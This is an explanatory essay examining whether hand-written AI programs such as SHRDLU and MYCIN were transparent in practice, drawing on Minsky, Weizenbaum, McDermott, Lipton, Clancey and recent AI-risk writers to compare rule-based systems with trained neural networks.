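# Were large hand-written AI systems ever transparent in practice?

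## What it means for a written program to be transparent

For the first decades of artificial intelligence research, people mostly wrote AI programs by hand. SHRDLU, from around 1970, moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. MYCIN advised doctors on infections, and R1 (later XCON) worked out which parts a computer order needed. Cyc is a decades-long attempt to write down common sense one statement at a time. The chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. All these systems are hand-written in the sense that their behaviour came mainly from rules, facts and procedures that people typed in. For today's language models, engineers instead choose the layout of a neural network, and an automatic training procedure sets the billions of numbers inside it.

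Some writers on AI risk have concluded from that difference that the makers of a hand-written artificial general intelligence (AGI) could see what it was doing and why, unlike the makers of a trained network. An AGI is a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work that people can do. Nobody has written one by hand, so nobody can check the claim directly. Existing hand-written systems are the nearest available evidence.

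### The premise and its proponents

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) give an early version of the idea in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. (Nick Bostrom is a philosopher; Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.) They imagine a bank whose loan program turns down black applicants and accepts equally qualified white ones, although the bank has not told it any applicant's race. If the program is a complicated neural network, they write, finding out why may prove nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of questions) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of quantities with probabilities for how each depends on its neighbours), an auditor may discover that it uses applicants' addresses and treats people from poor districts differently.

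Both methods that do well in this example learn from data. The comparison was between forms that a learned result can take, and it included no hand-written programs.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 MIRI post by Luke Muehlhauser, describes what he called a common view, though he doubted that the field had a consensus. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and inspecting it from the inside allows further checks. Logic-based systems, whose statements people typically write by hand, are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, though statistical ones are more widely used. Muehlhauser quotes Blay Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of old-style AI "are as nothing compared to" those of newer approaches. Whitby thought we can know that a neural network works, but typically never know exactly how.

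Muehlhauser also quotes Julia Galliers, who wrote in 1988 that a theory in the form of logical axioms is "open to examination". Her remark supports the premise less than it first seems to, because she was contrasting logic with hand-written computer code. She complained that the properties of a problem-solving program often belong to the system as a whole, so nobody can investigate what any one part contributes.

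Reading a program's code can still reveal problems that testing misses. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one commenter gave the example of quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. Someone who tests it on a thousand long random lists will probably find it fast every time, but studying the code makes it possible to construct the rare lists on which it becomes extremely slow, and an attacker can then send exactly those. The other person in the exchange replied that a serious tester would not have tried only random lists. That is fair, though a tester usually knows which odd lists to try because somebody has understood the method.

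Recent versions of the premise are blunter. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, titled the second chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted", and the book's *Resources for Chapter 2* describes modern AIs as unlike traditional handcrafted software. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a sceptical review of the book, accepts that engineers can read the logic of traditional software line by line, while nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they add up to. Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a human specifically programmed that in, and that generative AI "is not like that at all".

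Yudkowsky and Soares make their strongest claim in another page of the online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number inside it meant, including those that appeared only while it ran, and could have predicted with some confidence what changing any of them would do. The page also describes a demonstration in which researchers at the laboratory Transluce asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered 9.11. The researchers found that some of the most active positions in the network usually went with the attacks of 11 September, dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those positions, the model answered correctly.

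Yudkowsky applauded, then reflected that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. That is true of a program that short, but an AGI would be much longer.

### Three rules and four numbers

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In many hand-written AI systems, the important instructions are production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Suppose the bank in the thought experiment used three production rules.

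1. If the applicant moved house in the last two years, mark the applicant as unsettled.
2. If the applicant's district is on list L, mark the applicant as unsettled.
3. If the applicant is marked as unsettled and offers a deposit below 20 percent, refuse the loan.

Besides rules, the program needs assertions, which are single statements in a formal language that it treats as true. Here the assertions are that applicant 7 lives in district 9, that district 9 is on list L, and that applicant 7 offers a deposit of 10 percent. The rules and assertions together make up the knowledge base. A separate part, the inference engine, finds a rule whose conditions match the assertions, applies it, stores any result as a new assertion, and repeats this until it reaches a refusal or no rule can add anything. The bank lends to everyone the engine has not refused. For applicant 7, the engine applies rule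 2, which adds the mark, and then rule 3, which refuses the loan. An expert system such as MYCIN works the same way on a larger scale, with many rules that imitate a specialist's decisions.

A very small neural network can do this job too. It takes the three facts as ones and zeros (moved recently, district on the list, small deposit), multiplies each by a number, adds up the results together with a fourth number, and refuses the loan if the total is above zero. The numbers are the network's weights. Nobody types them in; the training procedure adjusts them little by little until the network's answers match a set of past decisions. Afterwards the row might look like this:

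0.93, 1.08, 2.21, −2.60

For applicant 7 the total is 1.08 + 2.21 − 2.60, or 0.69, and the network refuses. The row of weights and the list of rules give the same decision on all eight possible combinations of the three facts.

An auditor who suspects discrimination can point to rule 2 and ask who drew up list L. The rules don't mention race or show who lives in district 9, so the auditor will also want census data. In the network, the same policy is the number 1.08, which the auditor can find only by knowing the order of the inputs. That takes a minute when there are four numbers, but in a large network the results pass through many layers, and most of the numbers in the middle don't correspond to any question on the application form.

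### Readable, traceable, predictable, verified

People who call a program transparent may mean any of four things. A program is readable if a person can say what an individual line, rule or assertion means. It is traceable if, after it gives an answer, a person can list and follow the steps that led there. It is predictable if someone who knows the program can say beforehand what it will do in a new situation. It is verified if someone has proved mathematically that it has a stated property under stated assumptions.

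The bank's three rules have all four. We can prove that the program never refuses an applicant who offers a deposit of 20 percent or more, because only rule 3 refuses anyone and it applies only to deposits below 20 percent. The proof assumes that the engine applies the rules as written and that the clerk entered the deposit correctly.

Suppose a colleague adds a fourth rule: if the applicant is marked as unsettled and has a guarantor, remove the mark. Each rule is still easy to read, and the colleague presumably expects that applicants with guarantors will get their loans. Applicant 7 finds a guarantor. Once rule 2 has added the mark, rules 3 and 4 both apply, and the result depends on which one the engine runs first. If it runs the lowest-numbered rule first, rule 3 refuses the loan. If it runs the newest rule first, rule 4 removes the mark, rule 2 puts it back because district 9 is still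 on the list, and the program repeats these two steps forever without giving an answer.

The four rules don't determine which of these it will be. A person can still read the program and trace either run step by step, but someone who knows only the rules can no longer predict what the program will do. The proof about deposits still holds, because rule 3 is still the only rule that refuses anybody. But it doesn't address the new problem, because a proof covers only the property that somebody thought to state. This limit applies even to seL4, an operating-system kernel whose makers proved that it meets its specification.

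A program can also remain traceable after it becomes hard to read. If a programmer renames the mark "unsettled" as "G17" and leaves no note, the engine's record for applicant 7 is as complete as before (rule 2 added G17, and rule 3 refused the applicant because G17 was present), but a newcomer learns much less from it. The network's arithmetic is an extreme case, because a person can list every multiplication and still not know the reason for the result.

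It is also possible to prove how a program will behave without being able to read it, and researchers have done this with a trained network. In Muehlhauser's interview *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, the computer engineer Armando Tacchella describes work from 2009 with Luca Pulina. They replaced a small network with a coarser stand-in that takes a whole range of inputs and returns a range wide enough to contain every output the network could give. An automatic solver then checked whether that range ever left the permitted bounds. If it never did, the network could not leave them either, whatever the input. If it did, they tried the offending inputs on the network itself. This either revealed a real fault or showed that the stand-in was too coarse, in which case they refined it and ran the check again. The loop is not guaranteed to end, though Tacchella says a reasonable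 number of rounds was often enough. When Muehlhauser asked whether this had made the network more transparent, Tacchella replied that the method gave no further insight if transparency meant knowing which neuron carries out which rule of reasoning.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky list predictability separately from transparency. They grant that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its particular moves in order to build a better player than they were, and they expected the same of a safe AGI. Inspecting its design might confirm what kind of solution it was searching for but would not reveal which one it would find. So a hand-written system that surprises its makers does not by itself refute their version of the premise.

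### What happens with size

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three notions of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can take in the whole model at once, or can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. The bank's three rules are simulatable, which is why they are predictable. Decomposability, which is close to readability, means that each part has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, it can be proved that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. This notion does not apply to hand-written programs, which have no training procedure, though like verification it rests on proof.

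Lipton has no separate word for tracing, but he notes that the size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of any one path through it, which is why a separate word is needed. A tree of yes-or-no questions twenty levels deep has about a million end points. A person can follow the twenty answers that led to one of them without understanding the rest of the tree.

Lipton concludes from this that rule-based systems, like linear models and decision trees, are not intrinsically interpretable, and that "unwieldy rule lists" could be less transparent than compact neural networks. A list of ten thousand rules compared with the bank's four weights would be such a case. He argues from the limits of human attention and reports no experiment with readers, so the point at which a rule list becomes unwieldy remains open. His argument also concerns simulatability. Rule 2 means the same thing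 in a list of ten thousand rules as in a list of three, but a reader of the longer list can no longer say what the list will do.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that knowing how a scientific program works takes more than being able to read its code. One also has to understand how the code as written produces the result. Her example is climate models. Scientists build them by joining separate models of the atmosphere, the oceans, ice and vegetation, and they make the parts work together with kludges, local patches that have no justification in the theory. Enough of these patches can obscure which procedure the whole program carries out, even though human programmers wrote them and no training was involved.

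Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing the arithmetic of a neural network does not amount to knowing what it is thinking. That understanding is at too low a level to be much help, just as someone who asks how the differential in a car works does not want to hear about quantum fields. A rule in a very large knowledge base may also sit at too low a level. A list of four rules contains six pairs of rules that might interfere, as rules 2 and 4 did. A list of two hundred contains 19,900 pairs, and a list of a hundred thousand contains about five billion. Most of these pairs will not interfere, but someone has to know which ones do.

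Researchers can now read parts of the trained networks with which hand-written programs are compared. According to Amodei, by 2025 Anthropic had found over 30 million features (combinations of neurons that match a recognisable concept) of the billion or more that one mid-sized model may contain, and had traced a small number of the circuits that link them. In early 2026 Goodfire, a company that specialises in this work, still described AI as advancing at a staggering pace and the understanding of it as lagging behind.

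In the 2013 MIRI post, Muehlhauser asked how the transparency of a method changes with scale. He wrote that a logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but questioned whether this would still hold with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He suspected that the network might even have an advantage at that size, because one can query it for the probability of some proposition X, which is not necessarily possible with the rules. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this works only if the network has a node that means exactly X and somebody knows which node it is, whereas with logical rules one can at least try to prove things about X. Another pointed out that a Bayesian network can answer many questions that match no single node. The thread did not settle the question, and argument alone could hardly have done so. But people have written systems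 at both ends of Muehlhauser's range and far beyond it, and they left records of what they could read, trace, predict and prove in them.

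## SHRDLU and the first complaints that AI programs had become incomprehensible

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory between 1968 and 1970, according to his page about the program, *SHRDLU*. A person typed English sentences on a teletype and watched a screen that showed a table, a box, and some blocks and pyramids. The blocks and the arm that moved them existed only inside the computer.

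*Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) describes SHRDLU, a program that answered questions, carried out commands, accepted new facts and kept track of earlier actions and sentences in the conversation. It could also explain its actions. In the demonstration dialogue, the user asks why it cleared off a certain cube, and SHRDLU replies that it did so to put the cube on a large green one. The user keeps asking why until SHRDLU answers that the user had asked for it. SHRDLU stored each goal together with the larger goal behind it, so it could answer each "why" with the next larger goal.

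So SHRDLU was traceable, and people who had never seen its code could do some of the tracing. The record covered the arm's movements but not how the program interpreted sentences, which was more complicated.

SHRDLU used three parts to read a sentence. One held the rules of English grammar, one worked out meanings, and one reasoned about the blocks and planned moves. Ben-Avi, in the university course notes *Shrdlu*, calls Winograd's arrangement heterarchical, which means that any part could call on another in the middle of its work, instead of the parts running in series or one part controlling the others.

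The sentence "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" may refer to a pyramid that is now on a block and should go into the box, or to a pyramid that should go onto a block already in the box. Winograd (1973) explained how SHRDLU chose between these readings. The grammar part first finds a possible phrase, "the blue pyramid on the block". Before parsing continues, the meaning part turns the phrase into a description, and the reasoning part looks for a pyramid that fits it. If there is none, the grammar part drops that phrase, uses "the blue pyramid" instead, and treats "on the block in the box" as the place to put it.

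This avoids a lot of wasted work. It also means that nobody can tell from the grammar alone how the program will interpret that sentence, because the interpretation depends on where the pyramid is.

Winograd had also put much of the program's knowledge into procedures instead of separate statements. A statement that pyramids cannot support anything means the same thing wherever it is stored, but as a step in a procedure it matters only when something runs that procedure, and a newcomer has to find out when that happens. Someone who added a new kind of phrase to SHRDLU's grammar would need to know which meaning routines it set off, which searches those routines started, and what the grammar would do if a search failed. Ben-Avi's notes suggest that a version with much more knowledge would have needed an overall monitor to keep the parts in order. *The problem with SHRDLU*, a lecture slide from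 the University of St Andrews, lists both the mixing of language processing with planning and the difficulty of drawing general lessons from the program.

Neither SHRDLU's length nor the number of people who worked on it explains why it was hard to understand. One student wrote most of it, and *SHRDLU resurrection*, a web page about reviving the program, puts its source code at about 500 kilobytes, or very roughly two hundred printed pages.

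In its *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, the laboratory had already warned its military funder that AI work at many other centres had declined after an apparent success, because people had not understood the principles behind the performance and so had missed its limits. The *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* included a plan to move the language programs from blocks to electronics, but Winograd soon stopped work on SHRDLU and began a new system on different principles.

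Winograd's later remarks about SHRDLU were unflattering. In Norberg (1991), *An Interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, he recalled pressure to produce things that could be demonstrated, and said that AI had suffered from the resulting "Potemkin villages", which looked good in the demonstration but had too little structure behind them to work more generally.

Winograd did not think more careful coding would be enough. He wanted the computer to help, through a programming system with some knowledge of the program a person was building. He titled a 1973 conference paper *Breaking the Complexity Barrier again*. According to Wegner (1976), the "complexity barrier" arose as computers became cheaper and software projects more ambitious, until managing complexity was the main practical problem in computer science. Winograd returned to the problem in *Beyond Programming Languages* (1979) with the example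 of extending a program that schedules rooms. Every component he needed already existed in some form, and the hard part was joining them, especially for a person who did not know all of them well.

### Programs that grow by patches

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the MIT laboratory, had described the same trouble, rather cheerfully, before Winograd started on SHRDLU. *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (Minsky, 1967) attacked the belief that people can program a computer only if they know exactly what they want and how to get it.

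One of Minsky's examples was a question-answering program by Bertram Raphael, which decided whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part" by searching what people had already told it. After being told that a chain is part of a bicycle, it assumed that a power saw has a chain as a part. If it had also been told that somebody owned a chain, it had to compare the new subject with the earlier ones. Raphael admitted that the order of the sentences could make it choose the wrong meaning. Minsky compared this routine to a court that hears appeals from the rest of the program. The programmer writes the law but has only a sketchy idea of which cases will come up, and in a large program many such courts also refer cases to one another.

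Another example shows how a program gets into this state. Warren Teitelman's system PILOT let a programmer add "advice" to a program without knowing just where in it the advice would take effect. Teitelman was working on a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals eat the missionaries wherever they outnumber them. His first version got missionaries eaten. He therefore advised the part called "progress" to reject any position with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on one of them. (If the numbers on one bank are unequal, the missionaries must be outnumbered on one side or the other.)

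Even though the advice is correct, a missionary can still get eaten, because some earlier change may keep the program from consulting "progress" in certain positions. The programmer can study the whole program and repair the cause, or add another piece of advice about the new case. Minsky wrote that after enough partly understood patches the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". Several people working at separate consoles could keep improving the program while none of them understood all of it. Minsky replied "There isn't any one programmer" to those who say that a program does only what its programmer told it to do.

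He said this was already true of some big programs but didn't name them. It can happen in small programs too, as the bank's four rules showed.

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, quoted Minsky's passage as a warning in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had come to distrust much of his colleagues' work. In another chapter, "Science and the Compulsive Programmer", he describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe that obeys every law. This fits with Minsky's account, because each instruction does what its author wrote, but after years of patches nobody can say what the instructions will do together. Weizenbaum was mainly concerned that if no one understands why a program reached a decision, it becomes easy to act as though no one has to answer for it.

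John McCarthy, who headed Stanford's AI laboratory, attacked the moral argument of Weizenbaum's book in a review titled *An Unreasonable Book*. Benjamin Kuipers of the MIT laboratory thought the review well done, but sent McCarthy a list of good points he had found in the book. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) took Weizenbaum to be worried that people with no grasp of theory would hack together an intelligent program, which would teach us nothing about the mind. Kuipers thought this exceedingly unlikely, because the problems of intelligence are too hard to solve without a deep theory. He accepted that computers have a much greater capacity for unanticipated action than other machines, and he insisted that a human being must answer for what they do.

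This doesn't refute Minsky's point, since the programs he had in mind were already running and nobody claimed they were intelligent. As a forecast, Kuipers's argument has a mixed record. Engineers have since built very capable language models without a deep theory of intelligence, but by training them. If Kuipers was right about programs that people write, then whoever wrote an AGI by hand would have a theory of how it worked. That is a better reason to expect the AGI to be legible than the fact that a person wrote its code.

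Ronni Rosenberg explained why such a theory matters in a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980) argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to change it.

Rosenberg's main examples of large systems that people could understand were MACSYMA, which solved calculus problems, and DENDRAL, which used the theory of mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules from the masses of their fragments. Both relied on well-established theories that existed outside the program. A MACSYMA user who knows calculus can recognise a wrong answer without having read the code. But Rosenberg points out that although users can tell from the theory that something has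 gone wrong, they can't tell from it how to repair the program, and the code may still be a mystery to them.

In other cases there is no theory to consult. When Bank of America set out to computerise in the late 1960s, the designers found that no set of rules completely governed banking, because staff had handled unusual transactions informally and case by case. The bank had to invent the rules, and the new rules changed how it treated its customers. Someone who disagreed with the program could not show that it was wrong about banking, because its rules now partly defined banking.

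Rosenberg's evidence that incomprehensible systems were common is thin. She reports that most of the computer scientists she spoke to could name a favourite example, often a large operating system. She also mentions a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs who thought incomprehensible systems were the industry's most serious problem, but her footnote for this is the single word "Hearsay". Her account does show that people at the centre of the field were complaining about hand-written software decades before anyone complained about large neural networks, though it doesn't measure how much of any program its maintainers understood.

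### What is left when the names go

A hand-written program looks easier to understand than a network partly because its parts have English names. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, argued that his fellow AI researchers were fooling themselves with these names. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, sums up the complaint about "wishful mnemonics" as people naming a piece of code after what they would like it to do. Calling a procedure UNDERSTAND suggests a good deal to the reader, but the machine would run it in exactly the same way under any other name.

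McDermott suggested replacing a program's important names with meaningless symbols and seeing whether one still admired the program. Here is that test applied to three rules and three facts about a world like SHRDLU's.

| With names | With the names replaced |
|---|---|
| If x is ON y, then x is ABOVE y. | If x K7 y, then x Q2 y. |
| If x is ON y and y is ABOVE z, then x is ABOVE z. | If x K7 y and y Q2 z, then x Q2 z. |
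| If x is a PYRAMID and y is ON x, report IMPOSSIBLE. | If x is M4 and y K7 x, report R9. |
| CUBE is ON BLOCK. | P1 K7 P3. |
| BLOCK is ON TABLE. | P3 K7 P8. |
| SPIKE is a PYRAMID. | P5 is M4. |

A reader of the right-hand column can still recover quite a lot:

- P1 Q2 P8 follows, and the steps are easy to list. The first rule turns P3 K7 P8 into P3 Q2 P8, and the second rule combines that with P1 K7 P3.
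- One thing stands in Q2 to another exactly when a chain of K7s leads from the first to the second.
- The program always stops. It has four objects, so there are at most sixteen pairs it could add under Q2, and no rule ever removes anything.
- It will not report R9 on these facts, because nothing stands in K7 to P5. It would do so at once if somebody added P1 K7 P5.

As with the bank's mark G17, a reader can still trace the program after the renaming. The reader can also predict its output and prove things about it, as long as the predictions and proofs are about K7 and Q2. But the reader can no longer tell from the rules what the program is about. The same rules would suit an office where K7 means "reports to", Q2 means "works somewhere under", M4 means "is a trainee", and R9 is a warning because nobody may report to a trainee. P8 would then be the boss instead of the table.

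Some names in a program matter more than others. Anyone who learns that K7 means "on" can work out that Q2 means "above", because the rules define Q2 in terms of K7. Nothing in the rules defines K7, so its meaning has to come from its name or from something outside the program. SHRDLU's user could see the cube drawn on top of the block. The blocks also existed only inside the computer, so there was no real table that the program's facts could fail to match. That made names like ON unusually safe to take at face value in SHRDLU, but a name like UNDERSTAND is less so. Winograd made a similar point about conversation in his 1974 lectures, warning that people read their own ideas of what a program understands into its replies. ELIZA would ask for more about the user's family whenever a sentence contained the word "mother", even if the sentence was about a prince's mother.

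Yudkowsky, who now makes the strongest claims that hand-written software is legible, knew this argument well. His essay *Truly Part of You* quotes and recommends McDermott's test, which replaces the name STATE-OF-MIND with G1073.

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the test to challenge the common view that neural networks are less interpretable than systems built on logic or probability. His post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, takes a textbook diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks transparent with these words in it, but much less clear when random strings replace them. The mathematics never uses the words, and the same calculations could describe how a person's sleep depends on exercise and room temperature.

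Wentworth accepts the objection that diagrams were never meant to attach symbols to the world, but says that attaching them is the whole job of interpretability. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what a piece of the network corresponds to. Someone who writes "tree" beside a node in a diagram has not learned this, and in his view would find it no easier to check that the node tracks trees than if it were a neuron. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, since at least nobody can mistake its unlabelled parts for parts we understand.

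One objection is that a wrong label that a person chose is easier to find and correct than a meaning that nobody assigned. Suppose a nurse moves to a new town for a permanent hospital job, and the bank's program marks her as "unsettled". An auditor can read the name, look up the two rules that assign it, notice that they don't fit the word, and ask the person who wrote them what they were for. The auditor can then fix the problem by changing one rule or one name. A trained network has no author to ask and no definitions in words. A researcher has to guess what a neuron or group of neurons stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it, before any checking can start.

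The objection seems right to that extent, so "no more able" is too strong. A label gives the reader a first guess at the meaning, and in a rule-based program it usually comes with a definition too. But Wentworth is still right that the guess needs testing, and that neither the name nor the logic can test it. To find out whether "unsettled" identifies people who are likely to leave town, the bank would have to track what happened to its applicants, just as it would for a number in a network. Even in Cyc, where nearly all the concepts have recognisable names, a name shows what its author meant, not whether the assertions about it are true.

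Wentworth's last point is also stronger than it may appear. Nobody would take the number 1.08 in the bank's small network as a reason to think the refusal was fair. But "unsettled" sounds like a reason, and an official who reads it in the nurse's file may never look up the rule.

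## MYCIN: a program built to explain its answers

Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on serious bacterial infections. The program asked a doctor questions about a patient and then recommended antibiotics. Whenever it asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to read the rule behind it.

The MYCIN group's first grant application, in October 1973, already proposed a program that could explain what it knew and justify particular recommendations. The group also considered storing the medical knowledge as a network of linked facts, but its medical experts, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, found rules easier to understand because they could follow and criticise a chain of them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book about the project edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, defines an expert system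 as a program designed to solve complex problems at an expert's level, be understandable, and take in new knowledge easily.

MYCIN covered one narrow subject with a few hundred rules, and its makers cared about explanation, so it is close to the most favorable example for the view that hand-written AI systems were transparent.

### One consultation

In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle prints parts of a consultation about Fred Braun, aged 55. The laboratory had grown an organism from his blood but not identified it. MYCIN asked for his sex and age, the source of the sample, and the organism's shape and reaction to a standard dye. After about fifty questions it reported bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and listed four organisms the treatment should cover. It recommended gentamicin, which worked against all four, at 119 milligrams every eight hours for ten days, and added that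 the doctor should change the dose if the patient's kidneys were failing.

MYCIN chose its questions by working backwards from goals. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, traces this reasoning through another consultation, where the goal was to identify an organism from a blood culture.

1. MYCIN looked up the rules that could say something about an organism's identity. One of them, rule 3, needed to know the organism's category, meaning the family of bacteria it belonged to.
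2. The category became a new goal, and rule 37 could establish it. Suppose an organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold the dye), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch it in hospital. Rule 37 then gives strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.
3. MYCIN already had the first three facts. It had no rule for working out the fourth, so it asked the doctor whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

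When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed rule 37, listing the conditions it had already established, followed by the one still open. The doctor typed WHY again to ask why the category mattered, and MYCIN printed rule 3. The doctor then typed HOW and the number of a printed condition to ask how MYCIN had concluded that the organism was facultative. MYCIN cited rule 27 and the weight it had given to each possibility. When the doctor asked the same question about the dye, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the doctor's earlier answer.

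SHRDLU had also answered repeated "why" questions, but each answer gave only the next larger goal. MYCIN printed the general rule that connected one goal to the next, so a doctor could consider whether the rule was right for other patients too.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not done something. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it answered that the only relevant rule required a spherical organism and this one was a rod. Another user asked why it had not used rule 112 on an organism, and MYCIN printed a circular chain of rules. To identify the organism, it had tried rule 21, which led to rule 5 and then to rule 31, which needed the organism's category. Rule 112 could have supplied the category, but only if MYCIN already knew the organism's identity. Nobody could have found this circle by reading rule 112 alone. The inference engine detected it, skipped the rule and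 kept a record, whereas the bank's four-rule program would have looped forever.

These explanations were accurate partly because the group had built the rules from about 60 standard parts, each with a template for turning it into English, so MYCIN could translate the same rule that it ran. The printed rule therefore could not fall out of date, as a separate manual might have. But the routines that produced the explanations did not read the inference engine's code. The programmers had built their understanding of the engine into those routines, so the explanations could have gone wrong if the programmers had changed the engine without updating the routines.

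### The numbers beside the rules

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN gave each fact a certainty factor, a number from −1 (ruled out) to 1 (certain). Each rule had one too. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe works through an earlier version of rule 37, which required an aerobic organism and had no condition about the hospital. Suppose the certainty factors are 1.0 that the organism is gram-negative, .8 that it is a rod and .6 that it is aerobic. MYCIN takes the lowest, .6, as the certainty that all three conditions hold. It multiplies this by the rule's own factor, .8, to get a certainty of .48 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. If any condition is at .2 or below, MYCIN treats it as false and does not apply the rule.

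When several rules supported the same conclusion, each closed a fraction *y* of the gap between the current confidence *x* and 1, making the new confidence *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Scott and colleagues print the record for one organism that MYCIN identified as probably *E. coli*. The doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a confidence of .3, and rules 21, 84 and 3 raised the confidence to .47, .55 and .74 in turn. A reader can work out from the last step that rule 3 contributed about .42.

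So a doctor could trace the arithmetic as well as the logic, but it was harder to say what the numbers meant. Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the factors in rules about causes generally mixed two judgments: how likely a cause was, and how important it was to consider that cause when choosing treatment. A factor of .4 beside *E. coli* could therefore mean that *E. coli* was fairly likely, or that it was less likely but dangerous to miss, and the rule did not record why a person had chosen that number.

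### Why not give tetracycline to a child?

William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the project in January 1975. That April he wrote an essay about a single rule, as he later recounted in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). The rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients below a certain age (seven in his recollection, eight in his earlier account). He knew what every word meant, but he could not understand why the rule was correct.

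Clancey went on to build GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The rules didn't make good teaching material, though they should have if they held what the experts knew and anyone could read them. He explained the failure in a 1983 article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. An edited version appeared as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

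The reasoning behind the tetracycline rule is roughly that a growing child's body deposits the drug in developing bones. The drug also discolours the permanent teeth, which can turn black. People do not want black teeth, so doctors avoid the drug in young children. MYCIN contained only the first and last steps of this reasoning, the child's age and the advice against the drug, so a student who kept asking why could get only the rule.

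The missing steps matter because they help a doctor judge when to break the rule. If tetracycline is the drug that will stop an infection that might kill a child, a doctor who knows that the rule is there to prevent stained teeth may decide to prescribe it. Clancey gives another case in which doctors had to go beyond the rules. A kind of meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain) that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley turned up in the San Francisco Bay Area, after freak winds carried the organism to people who had never made the journey. A physician who knows how the disease spreads can make sense of this, but MYCIN's rules could not diagnose it.

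Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. So the experts could not always have supplied the missing reasons by adding a few lines, and an auditor who tracks down the person who wrote a rule may find that this person cannot say why it is true.

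### A condition that is there to save a question

Rule 535 concerned meningitis in alcoholics. In a slightly shortened form, it required all of the following:

1. The patient has meningitis.
2. The only evidence about the organism is circumstantial (there is no direct laboratory evidence).
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five held, the rule gave some weight to two organisms, *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) and *E. coli* (.2).

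Clancey explains that the fourth condition was there to control the questioning, though it looks like medical evidence, as if the rule were about how alcoholism affects adults. MYCIN checked conditions in order and stopped at the first that failed, so it never asked whether a small child was an alcoholic. Swapping conditions 4 and 5 would not have changed the rule's conclusion for any patient, but the program would have asked some strange questions. Nothing in the rule distinguished a condition that prevented a silly question from one that served as medical evidence, and in other rules age was medical evidence.

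The first three conditions served a different purpose. Their order made MYCIN determine whether there was meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial, and consider particular bacteria last. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy that a teacher would want to describe to students. But MYCIN contained no statement of this strategy beyond the order of the conditions, and Clancey's group had to draw diagrams of the goals to find it.

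Elsewhere the order of the questions was arbitrary. For a given goal, MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked whether the patient lived in crowded conditions, then about drinking, then whether the patient had caught the meningitis in hospital, and some questions later about burns. A student watching this would try to work out why an expert would ask in that order, but often one question came before another only because its rule had a lower number.

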